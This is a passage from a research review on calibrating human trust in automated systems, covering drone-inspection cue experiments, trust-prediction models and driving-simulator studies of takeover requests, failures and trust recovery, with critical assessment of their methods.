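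People may also choose automation because it is quicker or easier. To account for this, Okamura and Yamada propose multiplying P_man by a coefficient, γ, that is below 1 for someone reluctant to do the task by hand. With the storm figures, manual inspection would no longer count as the better choice for anyone whose γ was below about 0.58. But γ is difficult to estimate for a particular person. If researchers estimate it from the same choices they use to detect over-trust, they can attribute any amount of reliance to a dislike of manual work.

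*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes a wider form of this problem, in which researchers treat trust calibration and appropriate reliance as different concepts but measure them in largely the same way. The drone experiment shows that a written message changed reliance, but not whether participants came to expect less of the drone or simply did what the message suggested. The computer showed the message only when manual inspection was the better choice, so following it would have improved performance even if trust had not changed.

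A testbed called *CRiDiT* (2026) instead uses the size of the mismatch. It subtracts an estimate of the machine's trustworthiness from an estimate of the person's trust and displays a warning if the difference exceeds a threshold in either direction. Designers can lower the threshold where mistakes are more dangerous. This method is closer to the usual definition of calibration, but it requires a numerical estimate of trust, which Okamura and Yamada designed their inequalities to avoid.

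### When reliability falls and recovers

Okamura and Yamada's follow-up experiment, *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment* (2020), used the written message to warn people about under-trust as well as over-trust. Seventy participants inspected 24 checkpoints, and the weather changed after every eight. The drone was right 88% of the time in good weather and 50% in storms. Participants had 20 minutes and took about nine minutes on average, so the deadline could no longer explain why they relied on the drone.

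Among participants who started in good weather, the cued group chose manual inspection 19% of the time at first, 50% during the storm and 22% after it cleared. The uncued group's rate barely changed, at 23%, 28% and 26%. This makes the deadline a less likely explanation for the control group's behaviour in the original experiment.

The cue made much less difference for people who started in a storm. They chose manual inspection 45% of the time with cues and 46% without. When the weather cleared, these rates fell to 22% and 32%. The fall was statistically significant only in the cued group, but Okamura and Yamada did not test whether it was larger than the fall in the uncued group. The groups were also small, with 14 and 21 people, so this is weak evidence that cues correct under-trust.

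Uncued participants who faced the storm first also relied on the drone less than those who faced it after a run of good weather. The drone was equally reliable for both, so its earlier successes probably increased reliance during the storm. People could also learn without cues. In the second storm, the uncued group chose manual inspection 63% of the time, compared with 71% in the cued group. Cues may therefore be most useful the first time a reliable system becomes unreliable.

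The evidence on performance is less clear. For the storm that followed good weather, the conference paper gives a d′ of 1.02 without cues and 1.29 with them. Okamura's doctoral thesis, *Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Cooperation* (2020), gives 1.12 and 1.25 for the same groups, a difference about half as large.

The thesis also describes an experiment closer to driving. Thirty-two people guided a drone along a 10-kilometre course and could take over from its autopilot at any moment. The autopilot was 93% reliable in good weather, 69% in a storm and 91% when the weather cleared. Twenty other people steered entirely by hand and succeeded about 80% of the time throughout.

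A continuous task has no separate choices to count, so Okamura's program recorded every 0.12 seconds whether the person or the autopilot was steering. It counted the person as relying on the autopilot if the autopilot steered for more than half of a 12-second period. The cue appeared if the person was relying on the autopilot in the storm or steering mostly by hand in good weather.

Participants with cues steered by hand 51% of the time in good weather, 74% in the storm and 48% afterwards. For those without cues, the figures were 67%, 69% and 57%. The uncued participants' main mistake was therefore taking over too often while the autopilot was working well, the opposite of the main mistake in the pothole task. Forty per cent of participants said they had taken over when the drone seemed about to leave the course. They could watch it drift, and what they saw probably influenced them more than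 the reliability indicator.

The cued group strayed from the centre of the course by an average of 2.39 metres and the uncued group by 3.51 metres, a difference just short of statistical significance. The autopilot alone strayed by 2.72 metres, and people steering entirely by hand by 3.06 metres. The uncued group, who could choose between the autopilot and manual steering, did worse on average than either alone, although the differences among the groups were not significant overall.

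Okamura sees this experiment as a step towards using the method in cars, but a 12-second average would respond slowly in traffic. A driver who switches completely from manual control to automation has to leave it on for about six seconds before the average reflects the change. At 100 kilometres per hour, the car covers about 170 metres in that time.

The method also assumes that the person and the machine can each do the task and that the person chooses between them. But a driver supervising partial automation can over-trust the system just by looking away, without making a choice that the rule would flag.

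### Predicting over-trust while people watch driving videos

Okamura's rule detects over-trust only after someone has wrongly relied on a system. Kaneko and Yamada (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics with Dynamic SEM in Human-AI Cooperation*, tried to predict over-trust one step ahead, so that a cue could come before the mistake. They used the original drone data and a new driving experiment.

In the driving experiment, 49 people watched dashboard-camera clips in a web browser. The researchers told them that a self-driving car had filmed the clips and asked them to press the space bar whenever they felt danger. Pressing it turned a green frame around the video red but could not change what the car did, because the clips were recordings. The screen also showed the AI's current capability.

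The AI performed well in the first seven of the 22 scenes, poorly in the next nine and well again in the last six. Kaneko and Yamada divided each scene into four ten-second windows and recorded whether the participant intervened in each one. They counted it as over-trust if a participant did not intervene during the middle nine scenes, when the AI was supposed to be worse than a human driver.

Their prediction method, dynamic structural equation modelling, extends a technique for fitting several linked equations at once. A researcher draws a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, and a computer estimates how strong each effect is. Some variables, such as trust, can be hidden, and the computer infers them from observable ones. The dynamic version adds arrows from one time step to the next.

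Kaneko and Yamada's diagram has six variables: the AI's performance, the person's performance, the person's trust in the AI, whether they relied on it, whether they received a cue, and their state of calibration. The last is 1 for over-trust, 0 for appropriate trust and −1 for under-trust. The researchers based the arrows on earlier findings and their own intuition, and revised the diagram until its predictions were accurate enough. A computer search then found that the predictions were best when they used trust values from the current step and the one before.

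In simplified form, the equation for the state of calibration is a weighted sum:

predicted state = a − b × AI performance + c × human performance + d × trust − e × cue

If bad weather lowers the AI's performance from 0.9 to 0.5, the predicted state rises by 0.4 × b. Trust is still high because it depends partly on its earlier values, so the term d × trust stays large and the model predicts over-trust. The predicted state falls again if the person's trust declines or a cue appears. In the estimates from the drone data, cues reduced over-trust but, oddly, increased trust itself, although they were meant to warn people against relying on the drone.

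The model predicted the next step correctly 90% of the time for the drone and 98% for driving. Kaneko and Yamada compared it with standard methods that forecast a series from its own past values. The best of these scored 59% for the drone and 85% for driving. For the drone, the model's precision was 1.00 and its recall was 0.72, so it was right every time it predicted over-trust but missed 28% of the cases of over-trust.

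### What the accuracy figures are worth

Kaneko and Yamada calculated over-trust from what the person did and whether the AI was performing better or worse than a person would, rather than measuring it independently. The model receives both performance figures, so it can rule out over-trust in good weather without any information about the participant. The forecasting methods receive only past calibration states, so they have to predict when the weather will change.

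Much simpler rules would have beaten those methods on the drone data. If the model's false predictions were all misses and made up 10% of steps, over-trust occurred in about 36% of steps. Always predicting "no over-trust" would then be right about 64% of the time, which is better than 59%.

In Okamura and Yamada's original paper, 116 participants made 1,740 inspections, 696 of them in good weather, and chose automatic inspection about 656 times in the storm. A rule that predicts over-trust at every checkpoint in the storm and at none before it would therefore be right about 78% of the time, without using any information about the person. The model's 90% accuracy is 31 percentage points above the best forecasting method but only 12 above this rule.

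Even the reported 90% accuracy is probably too high. Kaneko and Yamada had decided to stop revising the diagram once accuracy reached 0.9, so the figure is partly a result of that decision. They also tested the model on the same data they had used to fit it. They had artificially enlarged the drone data, which created a pattern that repeated every 15 steps and may have made the next step easier to predict.

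The 98% for driving has a similar weakness because every participant saw the good and poor scenes in the same order. Someone who never pressed the space bar would count as over-trusting in all 36 windows of the poor scenes and as calibrated in the other 52. A model based on the assumption that the AI's performance would stay the same could predict this person's state in every window except at the two changes, which is also about 98% accuracy. Real participants probably varied more than this, since the forecasting methods were only 83% to 85% accurate and would have done better on such a steady series.

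The label "over-trust" is also doubtful here. A participant who watched closely, saw no danger for ten seconds and did not press the space bar would count as over-trusting if the scene belonged to the poor stretch. Whether that was a mistake depends on whether anything in those ten seconds called for action.

The paper also contains discrepancies. It describes the drone data as 15 checkpoints with a good AI followed by 15 with a poor one, with 96 participants receiving cues and 96 receiving none. In the original experiment, the weather worsened after six checkpoints, the goal was to inspect 22, and only 28 of the 116 people analysed were in the group without cues. The driving accuracy is 99% in the abstract but 97.8% in the text. The paper reports 49 participants, although 50 were recruited and two were removed.

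The model may still be useful, but a fair test would vary the order of good and poor performance and score the model on people whose data were not used to fit it. Kaneko and Yamada used the same diagram for both tasks but estimated the strength of each effect separately, with different participants, so the experiments do not show that trust changes in the same way in both. They have since applied the method to working with robots, in *Predicting Trust Dynamics for Human-Robot Collaboration*.

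### Choosing when to show a cue

Kaneko and Yamada planned to show a cue whenever their model predicted over-trust, but that prediction does not indicate whether a cue would help. Fukuchi and Yamada (2023), in *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction*, addressed this by predicting each person's behaviour both with and without a cue.

Participants had to read the characters in 60 distorted images, and could read each one themselves or leave it to an AI. The AI was right about half the time, but did much better on the styles of image it had trained on. The cue was the AI's confidence in its answer. A neural network trained on the choices of 151 earlier participants estimated how likely the person was to choose the AI with and without the cue, and it predicted those choices with 81.6% accuracy. The system then compared both estimates with the AI's chance of success.

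For one image, the AI had an 85.4% chance of being right. The network estimated a 65.7% chance that the participant would choose the AI with the cue and a 34.9% chance without it. Showing the cue would bring reliance closer to the AI's chance of success, so the system showed it. The participant correctly chose the AI.

Fukuchi and Yamada tested the system on 52 new people and compared them with the earlier participants, who had received cues at random. People in the random group assigned images less well when they received fewer cues, but with selective cues, the number of cues made little difference. Designers could therefore interrupt people less often without making their choices worse, although the two groups took part at different times.

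The network's predictions could still be badly wrong. One participant saw the AI fail three times in a row and switched to doing the task alone. Two images later, the network estimated a probability of about 96% that this person would choose the AI, with or without a cue. The system showed no cue, and the participant did not use the AI on an image that the AI would have recognized correctly. Fukuchi and Yamada suspect that the network had learned to associate the image's blue background with reliance and gave too little weight to what had just happened.

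Unlike Okamura's inequalities, the system also does not account for the person's skill at the task. When participants chose to read the images themselves, they got 84.4% right. If the AI has a 70% chance of being right and the person has an 84% chance, the person should do the task every time. The system would instead steer the person's probability of choosing the AI toward 70%.

*Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (2025) uses a contextual bandit, an algorithm that tries different options and learns which one gives the highest reward in each situation, to indicate when to rely on an AI. The indicator led to higher rewards when applied to data from earlier studies of AI-assisted decisions. This shows what people could gain by following the indicator, but they may not follow it.

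Other researchers vary the information people get from the AI. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), explanations that supported the AI's answer reduced under-reliance when people saw them only while their trust was low. Showing explanations all the time helped less and sometimes did harm, possibly because people then also saw many misleading ones.

A cue also depends on how well the system detects its own errors. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* (Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025) paired 16 people with two image classifiers that were each right 80% of the time. Each classifier prompted the person for help when its confidence was low. One measured confidence by the probability it had assigned to its chosen label, which is often a poor guide to whether the label is right. The other used a separate network trained to detect errors.

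In the first round, with eight participants, the classifiers also adjusted to their partner's behaviour. At first, each asked for help when its confidence was below 50%. This threshold fell by five points if the person declined to help and rose by five if the person stepped in without a request. In the second round, with eight other participants, a neural network decided when to ask for help, using a prediction of the person's trust.

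Over 50 images in the first round, participants let through an average of 4.75 errors by the ordinary classifier and 2.37 by the classifier with better self-assessment. They took over unnecessarily an average of 9.37 times with the ordinary classifier and 4.1 times with the other. Person and machine together were right on 90% of images with the ordinary classifier and 95% with the other. Participants reported about 34% more trust in the classifier with better self-assessment. The second round had similar results.

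Both classifiers adapted to the person in both rounds, so this comparison isolates the benefit of better self-assessment and does not show whether predicting trust added any benefit. The participants were engineers and scientists who had experience with AI. They viewed clear photographs of single objects, such as ships and dogs, so they could usually correct the machine whenever it prompted them for help.

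## Simulator experiments with failures within one session

In a driving simulator, people sit at a steering wheel in front of screens, let the car drive itself and can take over at any time. Most simulator experiments on trust follow the same plan. Participants practise, switch on the automation and do something else, such as play a game or watch a video. The car drives without errors for a while, then issues a takeover request or fails, and afterwards drives without errors again. At set points the researchers ask participants how much they trust the car, usually on a scale from 1 to 7.

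Trust can fall and return within minutes, so researchers who ask about it only before and after a drive, rather than repeatedly during it, may miss the change.

### Takeover requests and malfunctions on a first drive

Kraus and colleagues ran two such experiments at Ulm University with a simulated Level 3 car. In the first, 31 people played Tetris on a tablet while the car drove along a motorway and overtook slower traffic. The simulation paused after each overtaking manoeuvre, and they filled in a short trust questionnaire. All 31 received a takeover request after the second manoeuvre. For 16 of them, the car also malfunctioned halfway through the drive. It signalled the malfunction visibly and audibly, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road.

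Trust grew with use. Among the 15 people who saw no malfunction, it rose from 4.88 before the drive to 5.72 after the seventh manoeuvre, despite the takeover request. The table gives the average ratings around each event in both experiments.

| Event | Before | Just after | Next rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| First takeover request | 5.52 | 5.28 | 5.52 |
| Malfunction, first experiment | 5.69 | 5.06 | 5.74 |
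| Second takeover request | 5.86 | 5.47 | 5.27 |
| Malfunction, second experiment, little explanation | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 |
| Malfunction, second experiment, fuller explanation | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 |

In the first experiment, trust fell more after the malfunction than after the first takeover request, but it had recovered by the next rating in both cases. A little of the drop after the malfunction may come from the questionnaire, which had seven questions at that point and five at the ratings before and after. People who saw no malfunction also gave slightly lower ratings on the longer version, by 0.11 points.

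The second takeover request came near the end of the session, and trust was still falling at the last rating. Kraus and colleagues describe this as a more permanent loss. However, participants gave only one rating after the automation was back on, so trust may have had too little time to recover.

The second experiment, with 47 people and no takeover requests, tested whether explaining a possible malfunction in advance reduces the loss of trust when it occurs. About half the participants learned that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a truck, could confuse the car's sensors, and that the car would then stop safely. They also experienced such a stop during practice. The others heard only that the car would enter a safe mode if it malfunctioned. The fuller explanation did not significantly lower initial trust. After the malfunction, trust fell by 0.08 points in the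 group given the fuller explanation and by 0.47 points in the other group.

These two groups had only 11 and 12 members. Kraus and colleagues also tested each group's dip separately and found only one significant, which is weaker evidence of a difference between the groups than a direct comparison would be. In their first experiment, everyone had already experienced a malfunction during practice without hearing the reason for it, and trust still dropped by 0.63 points. Knowing the cause therefore probably helped more than rehearsing the malfunction.

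### A takeover request or no warning

Mishler and Chen (2020) compared a takeover request with a silent failure in *The Rise, Fall, and Repair of Trust for Automated Driving Systems*. Mishler's (2019) thesis, *Whose Drive Is It Anyway?*, reports the full results. In the experiment, 122 students supervised a partially automated car with their hands on the wheel. They made seven short drives, by day or by night, and rated their trust after each.

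In the fourth drive, roadworks blocked the car's lane. For one group, the car changed lanes by itself. For another, it beeped about six seconds before impact to request a takeover. For the third, it carried on towards the roadworks without warning. The drive ended straight afterwards, so participants gave their ratings with the event fresh in mind.

Trust rose over the first three drives. After the fourth, it held steady in the group whose car had changed lanes and fell in the groups whose car had requested a takeover or failed. Mishler's test statistics imply that, compared with the lane-change group, trust was then about 0.7 standard deviations lower in the takeover-request group and about 0.9 lower in the failure group. The difference between those two groups could be due to chance, but a further test did not establish that they were equivalent. Darkness had no detectable effect on trust,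 perhaps because the students did not find the night drives harder.

Among drivers who received a takeover request, 98% avoided the roadworks, compared with only 38% of the failure group, who received none. Most of the failure group had therefore just crashed, yet they trusted the car only slightly less than drivers who had been warned and steered round the obstacle. Mishler suggests that drivers may see an unexplained request as a failure too, because the car has stopped driving and they don't know why.

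Over-trust after three faultless drives may not explain the crashes. Mishler did not track participants' gaze, so he could not tell whether they saw the roadworks and expected the car to react, or had stopped paying attention. They also had only six seconds to notice that the car was not reacting, and even the drivers who avoided the roadworks without a warning took about four seconds to respond.

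Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes*, found a clearer difference in trust between failures with and without a warning. Their 50 participants each made four drives of about five minutes, and in every drive the car began to follow the vehicle in front too closely. In two of the drives, a message to brake appeared on the screen. Trust averaged 4.66 after drives with the warning and 3.90 after drives without it. The difference was about 1.1 points in light traffic and 0.5 in heavy traffic.

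Each participant experienced both kinds of failure, which makes this comparison more sensitive than one between separate groups. However, the trust score is a loose measure of trust, because it averages answers to three questions and only one was about whether the system was trustworthy. The other two were about whether participants understood the system and whether they agreed with its decisions. A warning would make almost any system easier to understand, so it could raise the score without raising trust.

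Trust can rise over repeated takeover requests, as it did in *From Overtrust to Distrust* (2025), where 26 young drivers in South Korea responded to four requests while doing a search task on a tablet. By the third request, trust had risen by 1.37 points among drivers who began with below-average trust and by 0.69 among the others. Some of this gap is probably a statistical artefact, because people who happen to give an unusually low first rating tend to give a higher one next time, but that cannot explain why the others' trust also rose.

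Drivers' expectations may explain why this result differs from Mishler's. His participants had heard that there was a small chance of a takeover request, so a request could count against the car. In the Korean study, requests were a routine part of the session and drivers had already practised with one, so each further request could show them that the car reliably recognised its limits. The surprise of a request also seems to wear off. *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues, 2021) describes earlier work by Hergeth's group in which the first request strongly lowered trust, but trust then grew from the first request to the eighth.

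### Driving in higher risk

Ebinger and colleagues tested how drivers respond when the drive becomes riskier. Their 40 participants, who had little or no experience of automated driving, each made three drives of about 15 minutes along the same 33 kilometres of motorway. They could watch YouTube while the car drove. On the first drive, the weather was sunny and the system worked well. On the second, heavy rain reduced visibility, and the car swerved slightly towards the lane marking four times. The researchers also told participants that half their payment depended on how well this drive went, although everyone later received the full amount.

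Average trust was 5.72 in the low-risk drive and 3.77 in the high-risk drive. Drivers took manual control an average of 1.32 times in the low-risk drive and 3.32 times in the high-risk drive. They spent 42% of the low-risk drive looking at the video rather than the driving, compared with 27% of the high-risk drive. All three differences were statistically significant, and Ebinger and colleagues conclude that drivers respond appropriately to risk.

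However, the drives differed in more than risk. A swerve suggests that the car may be unreliable, so seeing one could lower a driver's trust regardless of the rain or the money. The timing of the questions probably strengthened this effect, because the researchers asked for ratings 10 seconds and 90 seconds after each swerve. The average of 3.77 therefore describes trust shortly after a swerve, rather than trust in a car driving steadily through rain.

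Every participant did the low-risk drive first. Ebinger and colleagues argue that this order would, if anything, have hidden the effect, because trust tends to grow with use. That is plausible for trust, but drivers may also have looked up more on the second drive because they were bored with the videos.

### Early and late failures

In the third drive, Ebinger and colleagues made the car fail outright twice, each time swerving into the neighbouring lane for about 20 seconds. Half the drivers experienced the failures about 4 and 9 kilometres into the drive, and the other half at about 22 and 27 kilometres. The researchers expected early failures to reduce trust more, because new users understand the system less well and find failures harder to explain.

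Compared with each driver's rating just before the failure, trust fell by an average of 31% after an early failure and 35% after a late one. This difference was not significant. Each group had about 20 drivers, so the estimate is rough, and the data would also fit a drop that was 19 percentage points larger after a late failure than after an early one, or 12 points smaller.

Before the early failure, participants had already driven for half an hour and seen four slight swerves. The researchers told them that each drive used a different version of the system, but participants may still have carried over their impressions from earlier drives. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the effect of a failure in the first minutes of owning a car.

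Two earlier studies of other kinds of automation had reached opposite conclusions about whether early or late failures damage trust more. Ebinger and colleagues think this is because the studies measured trust differently. Late failures seemed worse in the study where participants filled in a questionnaire after the session, while early failures seemed worse in the study where researchers added up changes in trust during the session.

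One pattern of trust can produce both results. Suppose, as an invented example, that trust stands at 6, falls to 4 after a failure and then regains half a point at each rating until it is back at 6. If the failure comes just before the third of eight ratings, trust averages 5.4 and ends at 6. If it comes just before the seventh, trust averages 5.6 and ends at 4.5. The early failure gives the lower average and the late one gives the lower final rating, although drivers reacted to both in the same way. Comparing the ratings just before and just after each failure avoids this problem.

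The losses were also much larger than those in the Ulm experiments, where a malfunction lowered trust by about 11% in the first experiment and by 8% in the second among people who had heard little about it. The studies used different questionnaires, and the failures also differed. The car in the Ulm experiments announced a fault and parked itself, which gives a driver far less reason for alarm than a car that drifts into the next lane.

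### How quickly trust and monitoring recover

Ebinger and colleagues found that trust in the group with early failures dropped at the first rating after the first swerve. Ten seconds after the second swerve ended, trust was significantly higher than at the previous rating. It kept rising over the next two ratings and had fully recovered by the end of the drive. The rise despite a second failure is odd. Perhaps drivers had learned from the first swerve that the car would return to its lane, so the second gave them no new reason to distrust it.

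Drivers' monitoring changed faster than their trust. They looked at the road more when the car failed and went back to their videos soon after it stopped failing, while their trust was still rising. By the end, they watched the road about as much as at the beginning. A researcher looking only at gaze would have concluded that trust recovered sooner than the drivers reported.

Ebinger and colleagues say they cannot tell whether monitoring really recovers faster than trust or whether their data were too coarse to show a slower return. They asked about trust at precise moments but averaged gaze over whole minutes, and they had usable gaze data from only 19 drivers in this group. Monitoring seemed to keep changing a little after its initial return, but the change was not significant.

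In other experiments, trust recovered only partly or not at all. An obvious explanation is that participants saw less faultless driving after the failure. The table compares how much faultless driving they saw in each experiment.

| Experiment | Faultless driving after the last failure | Trust at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Kraus and colleagues, malfunction | Three or four rated stretches | Back to its earlier level |
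| Ebinger and colleagues, early failure | About 11 minutes | Back to its earlier level |
| Mishler, request or failure | Three drives, 15 to 18 minutes | Partly recovered |
| Correa-Jullian and colleagues | None | Well below its earlier level |

In Correa-Jullian and colleagues' experiment, the share of participants who agreed that they would feel safe in an automated vehicle fell from 74% before the experiment to 28% afterwards. This could be because the car failed in every test drive, so participants had good reason to trust it less and saw no faultless driving that might have rebuilt their trust.

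The amount of faultless driving after the failure cannot explain Mishler's result, because his participants saw more of it than Ebinger's did and regained less trust. Their trust rose after the fourth drive but then levelled off below its earlier peak. Each of the last three drives contained about five hazards, such as pedestrians and merging cars, so the car handled roughly fifteen in a row. In Yang and colleagues' picture-memory task, by contrast, three or four successes made up for an error.

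Trust may have stayed down in the failure group partly because most of its participants crashed, which is a worse outcome than a swerve that ends safely. But trust also stayed down in the takeover-request group, where almost nobody crashed.

The wording of the question is a more plausible explanation. Ebinger and colleagues asked how much drivers trusted the system "at the moment", while Mishler told participants to rate the system as a whole, across all the drives. Six faultless drives out of seven is a worse record than three out of three, so participants who followed Mishler's instruction should have rated the system lower at the end than before the failure. Ebinger and colleagues may have measured how safe drivers felt at that moment, and Mishler how they judged the car's record.

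### Do ratings predict what drivers do?

When risk increased in the experiment by Ebinger and colleagues, average ratings, takeovers and gaze all indicated lower trust. These averages do not show that the drivers who lost the most trust were also those who took over or looked up most often.

Payre, Perelló-March and Birrell (2023), in *Under pressure*, looked at individual drivers. Their 37 participants did word-search puzzles while a Level 3 car drove them along a motorway. In one drive, the indicator lights failed to appear on the car's displays when the car overtook. In another, a ransomware message filled the central screen, addressed the driver by name and demanded £200 in Bitcoin. A third drive had no failure. The car drove normally throughout and issued no takeover requests.

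No drivers took over in the drive without a failure, six took over after the indicator failure, and nine took over after the ransomware message. Fewer drivers returned to their puzzles after the ransomware message (24) than after the indicator failure (32). Yet average trust ratings did not differ significantly among the three drives.

After both failures, drivers who had taken over reported less trust than those who had not, but the group average hid this difference. If only a quarter of drivers lose enough trust to take over, that average may hardly change. However, Payre and colleagues collected the ratings after each drive, so taking over may instead have led drivers to conclude that they did not trust the car.

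A takeover does not necessarily mean that the driver noticed the failure. Of the six people who took over after the indicator failure, only one reported noticing that the indicators were missing. The other five may have disliked how the car was overtaking, or sensed that something was wrong without knowing what. Taking over was also not always safer, as one driver crashed four seconds after taking control from a car that was driving correctly.

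Petkac, Sato and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociation of subjective and objective measures of trust in vehicle automation*, compared drivers' trust ratings with the position of their hands. They assigned 25 drivers to a "Level 2" or a "Level 3" group. The simulated car behaved identically for both groups, and only the instructions differed. Each driver went through eight near-collisions with a vehicle that an experimenter steered from a second simulator. The researchers scored hand position from 1 (hands resting in the lap) to 5 (a hand at the top of the wheel) and took higher scores to mean less trust.

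The Level 2 group averaged 3.60 for hand position and the Level 3 group 2.45, a significant difference, while trust ratings were similar in both groups. Petkac and colleagues conclude that behaviour can reveal aspects of trust that questionnaires miss. A simpler explanation may be that participants followed instructions, since the researchers had told only the Level 2 group to keep their hands on the wheel.

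The comparison within groups avoids this problem but only weakly supports the measure. Drivers' hands moved very slightly up the wheel as a collision approached. In the Level 3 group, drivers who reported more distrust kept their hands lower, although higher hands are scored as a sign of distrust. Petkac and colleagues also gave the questionnaires only before and after the whole series of near-collisions, so they might have missed a brief loss of trust.

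The Korean study, *From Overtrust to Distrust*, tested whether growing trust makes drivers slower to take over. Trust rose over the four takeover requests, but reaction times did not change significantly. The 90% confidence interval for the change from the first request to the fourth ran from 0.21 seconds faster to 0.47 seconds slower. At 100 kilometres per hour a car covers about 13 metres in 0.47 seconds, so the study does not rule out a delay that could matter in an emergency. For every driver, the first request also involved a broken-down vehicle and the fourth a pedestrian, so a difference between the situations could have hidden an effect of trust.

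Drivers who reported more trust got through more of the search task, with a correlation of 0.43. The reported significance level is too strong for 26 drivers but fits 104 observations, which suggests that the analysis treated each driver's four results as independent. Trust and performance both improved during the session, so practice at finding circles on a tablet could have produced part of the correlation even if trust had no effect on attention. Drivers were also told to score as highly as possible and then take over as fast as possible, which left them little freedom to act on their trust.

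People's trust ratings may also adjust sooner than their decisions about taking over. Ayoub and colleagues showed 42 students 30 short videos of automated driving in each of three sessions. The first ten videos showed either only successes or only failures. In the next twenty, the car succeeded 95%, 80% or 70% of the time, depending on the session. Each video paused before the critical moment, and the students said whether they would take over. Trust ratings quickly adjusted to the car's accuracy, whatever the first ten videos had shown, but takeover decisions continued to differ between students who had first seen successes and those who had first seen failures.

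Ayoub and colleagues counted how often a viewer's decision matched what the car turned out to be capable of. This score depends on the car's accuracy as well as the viewer's choices, so someone who never chose to take over would score 95% with the best car and 70% with the worst. The lasting difference between the two starting groups is more informative than differences between accuracy levels, but it still comes from answers to a question about a video, given during a nine-second pause that no real driver would have.

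### What simulators leave out

Nobody can be hurt in a simulated crash, so researchers try to create other stakes with money, as Ebinger and colleagues did, or with a personal threat such as the ransomware message. Losing part of a participation fee is still much less serious than being injured or injuring someone else, so drivers may tolerate a swerve in a simulator that would make them switch the system off for good on a real road.

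Most simulators also don't let drivers feel the car move. Mishler's participants sat at a desk with a single monitor and a game-console steering wheel. A driver on a real road can feel the car brake or drift even while looking at a phone, but someone looking away from a monitor cannot. Silent failures may therefore be easier to notice on the road, at least when they change how the car moves.

Other features of the experiments make drivers more vigilant than they would be in everyday use. Ebinger's car left its lane twice in 33 kilometres. At that rate, someone driving 15,000 kilometres a year would experience about 900 lane departures. Participants also know they are in an experiment and that something is likely to happen. A researcher who asks every two minutes how much they trust the car reminds them to think about whether they should. In the second Ulm experiment, a tone sounded once a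 minute, and participants had to respond by looking at the road and touching the wheel.

The participants were mostly young, with average ages of about 20 in Mishler's experiment, 23 in the Korean one and 26 in the one by Correa-Jullian and colleagues. Few had used such a system before, and in most of the experiments they used it for less than an hour. Their ratings are first impressions, which may change over days or months of use.

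If these distortions affect everyone in an experiment, for example by making them unusually alert, a comparison between drivers with and without a warning can still be sound. The absolute figures are much less likely to carry over to real driving. For instance, 38% of students avoided the roadworks without a warning, but that figure depends on the six seconds they had, the single screen in front of them and the three faultless drives they had just finished.

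## Simulator studies that repeat drives over days or months

A few laboratories have invited the same people back to the simulator on several days, which is closer to how people use a car, for example to commute. Between drives, people may forget which situations the car handled poorly, or lose some of the confidence they had gained. Over many drives, they may also form habits, such as reaching for the phone as soon as the car starts steering. Researchers cannot observe these changes if they see each person only once.

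Researchers who test drivers only once may mistake a reaction to the novelty of the first visit for a lasting one. Andersson, Habibovic and Rizgary tested drivers twice in *First encounter effects in testing of highly automated vehicles* (2021). The second time, the drivers were more relaxed, spent more time looking away from the road and found it easier to concentrate on activities such as reading.

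### Five drives through a city

In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), 45 participants each made five 25-minute drives along the same simulated city route, with one or two days between drives. The researchers based this interval on Hermann Ebbinghaus's nineteenth-century work on memory, which suggests that most forgetting happens in the first 30 hours or so.

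The car obeyed traffic lights and signs and responded to pedestrians. Before every drive, an experimenter reminded participants that they had to monitor the car and the road. The experimenter also asked them to imagine driving home after a busy day and to make the journey as comfortable as possible. Participants had a tablet with quizzes and videos within reach and a holder for their phone. A driver monitoring system warned anyone who looked away from the road for more than five seconds at a stretch, or for ten seconds out of thirty.

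For 22 participants, the car handled everything until near the end of the last drive. For the other 23, it reached five system limits in every drive. Three always came at the same places, namely two left turns with two lanes and a give-way junction. The other two depended on conditions, such as heavy rain or a postal van that the car would have had to steer around. Each time, four seconds before the automation switched off, the car used a message and a sound to signal that the driver had to take over.

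Participants filled in a trust questionnaire before and after each drive. In both groups, average trust tended to rise slightly during a drive and fall slightly before the next one, especially early on. Ratings given before driving rose over the five sessions. In the group without limits, for instance, they were significantly higher before the fourth and fifth drives than before the first. Ratings given after driving did not change significantly, although the silent failure lowered the last ones.

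This pattern may mean that people gained most of their trust on the first drive, and that afterwards the change was in how much of it they kept between sessions. Forgetting may only partly explain the losses between sessions. A smooth drive can also put people in a good mood, which would raise a rating they give a few minutes later but would be gone by the next visit.

Participants looked away from the road about 20% of the time in every drive, with no significant change over the sessions or difference between the groups. Nkusi and colleagues think the driver monitoring system may have prevented a larger change. The average was well below the one-third the system tolerated, so most drivers can't have been at the limit all the time, but they may have learned to look up before it warned them.

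The length of single glances seemed to change more. In the group without limits, glances away from the road grew longer between the first drive and the fourth, then shortened in the fifth. Participants knew that the fifth session was the last, and after four uneventful drives some may have suspected that something would happen. In the group with limits, glances lengthened only slightly. The researchers did not test these changes statistically, so they could be due to chance.

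If the change was real, it would matter even with the total at 20%, or 12 seconds in every minute. A driver could spend those seconds on twelve one-second glances away from the road or four three-second glances. At 50 kilometres per hour, the car travels 14 metres during each shorter glance and 42 metres during each longer one, which is enough for a pedestrian to step out unnoticed.

### Did the announced limits lower trust?

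Across all ten ratings, trust on a five-point scale averaged 3.54 in the group without limits and 3.21 in the group with limits, a statistically significant difference. Nkusi and colleagues conclude that system limits calibrate trust. This is plausible, since a car that needs help five times per drive deserves less trust than one that needs none. But the conclusion holds only if the two groups would otherwise have trusted the car equally, and there is good reason to doubt that.

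The researchers did not assign people to the groups at random. They ran the group without limits from March to May 2024, then recruited new people and ran the group with limits from September to November. Before the first drive, when nobody had yet met a limit on the route, the group with limits already trusted the car less, by 0.74 standard deviations. Before the fifth drive the gap was 0.86 standard deviations, but the study had too few people for such a small increase to mean much.

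If the limits had been lowering trust, the gap should have widened from drive to drive. Statistical tests showed no significant widening, and trust before the drives rose in both groups. The same tests give little support to the researchers' suggestion that trust was less volatile among people who had encountered limits.

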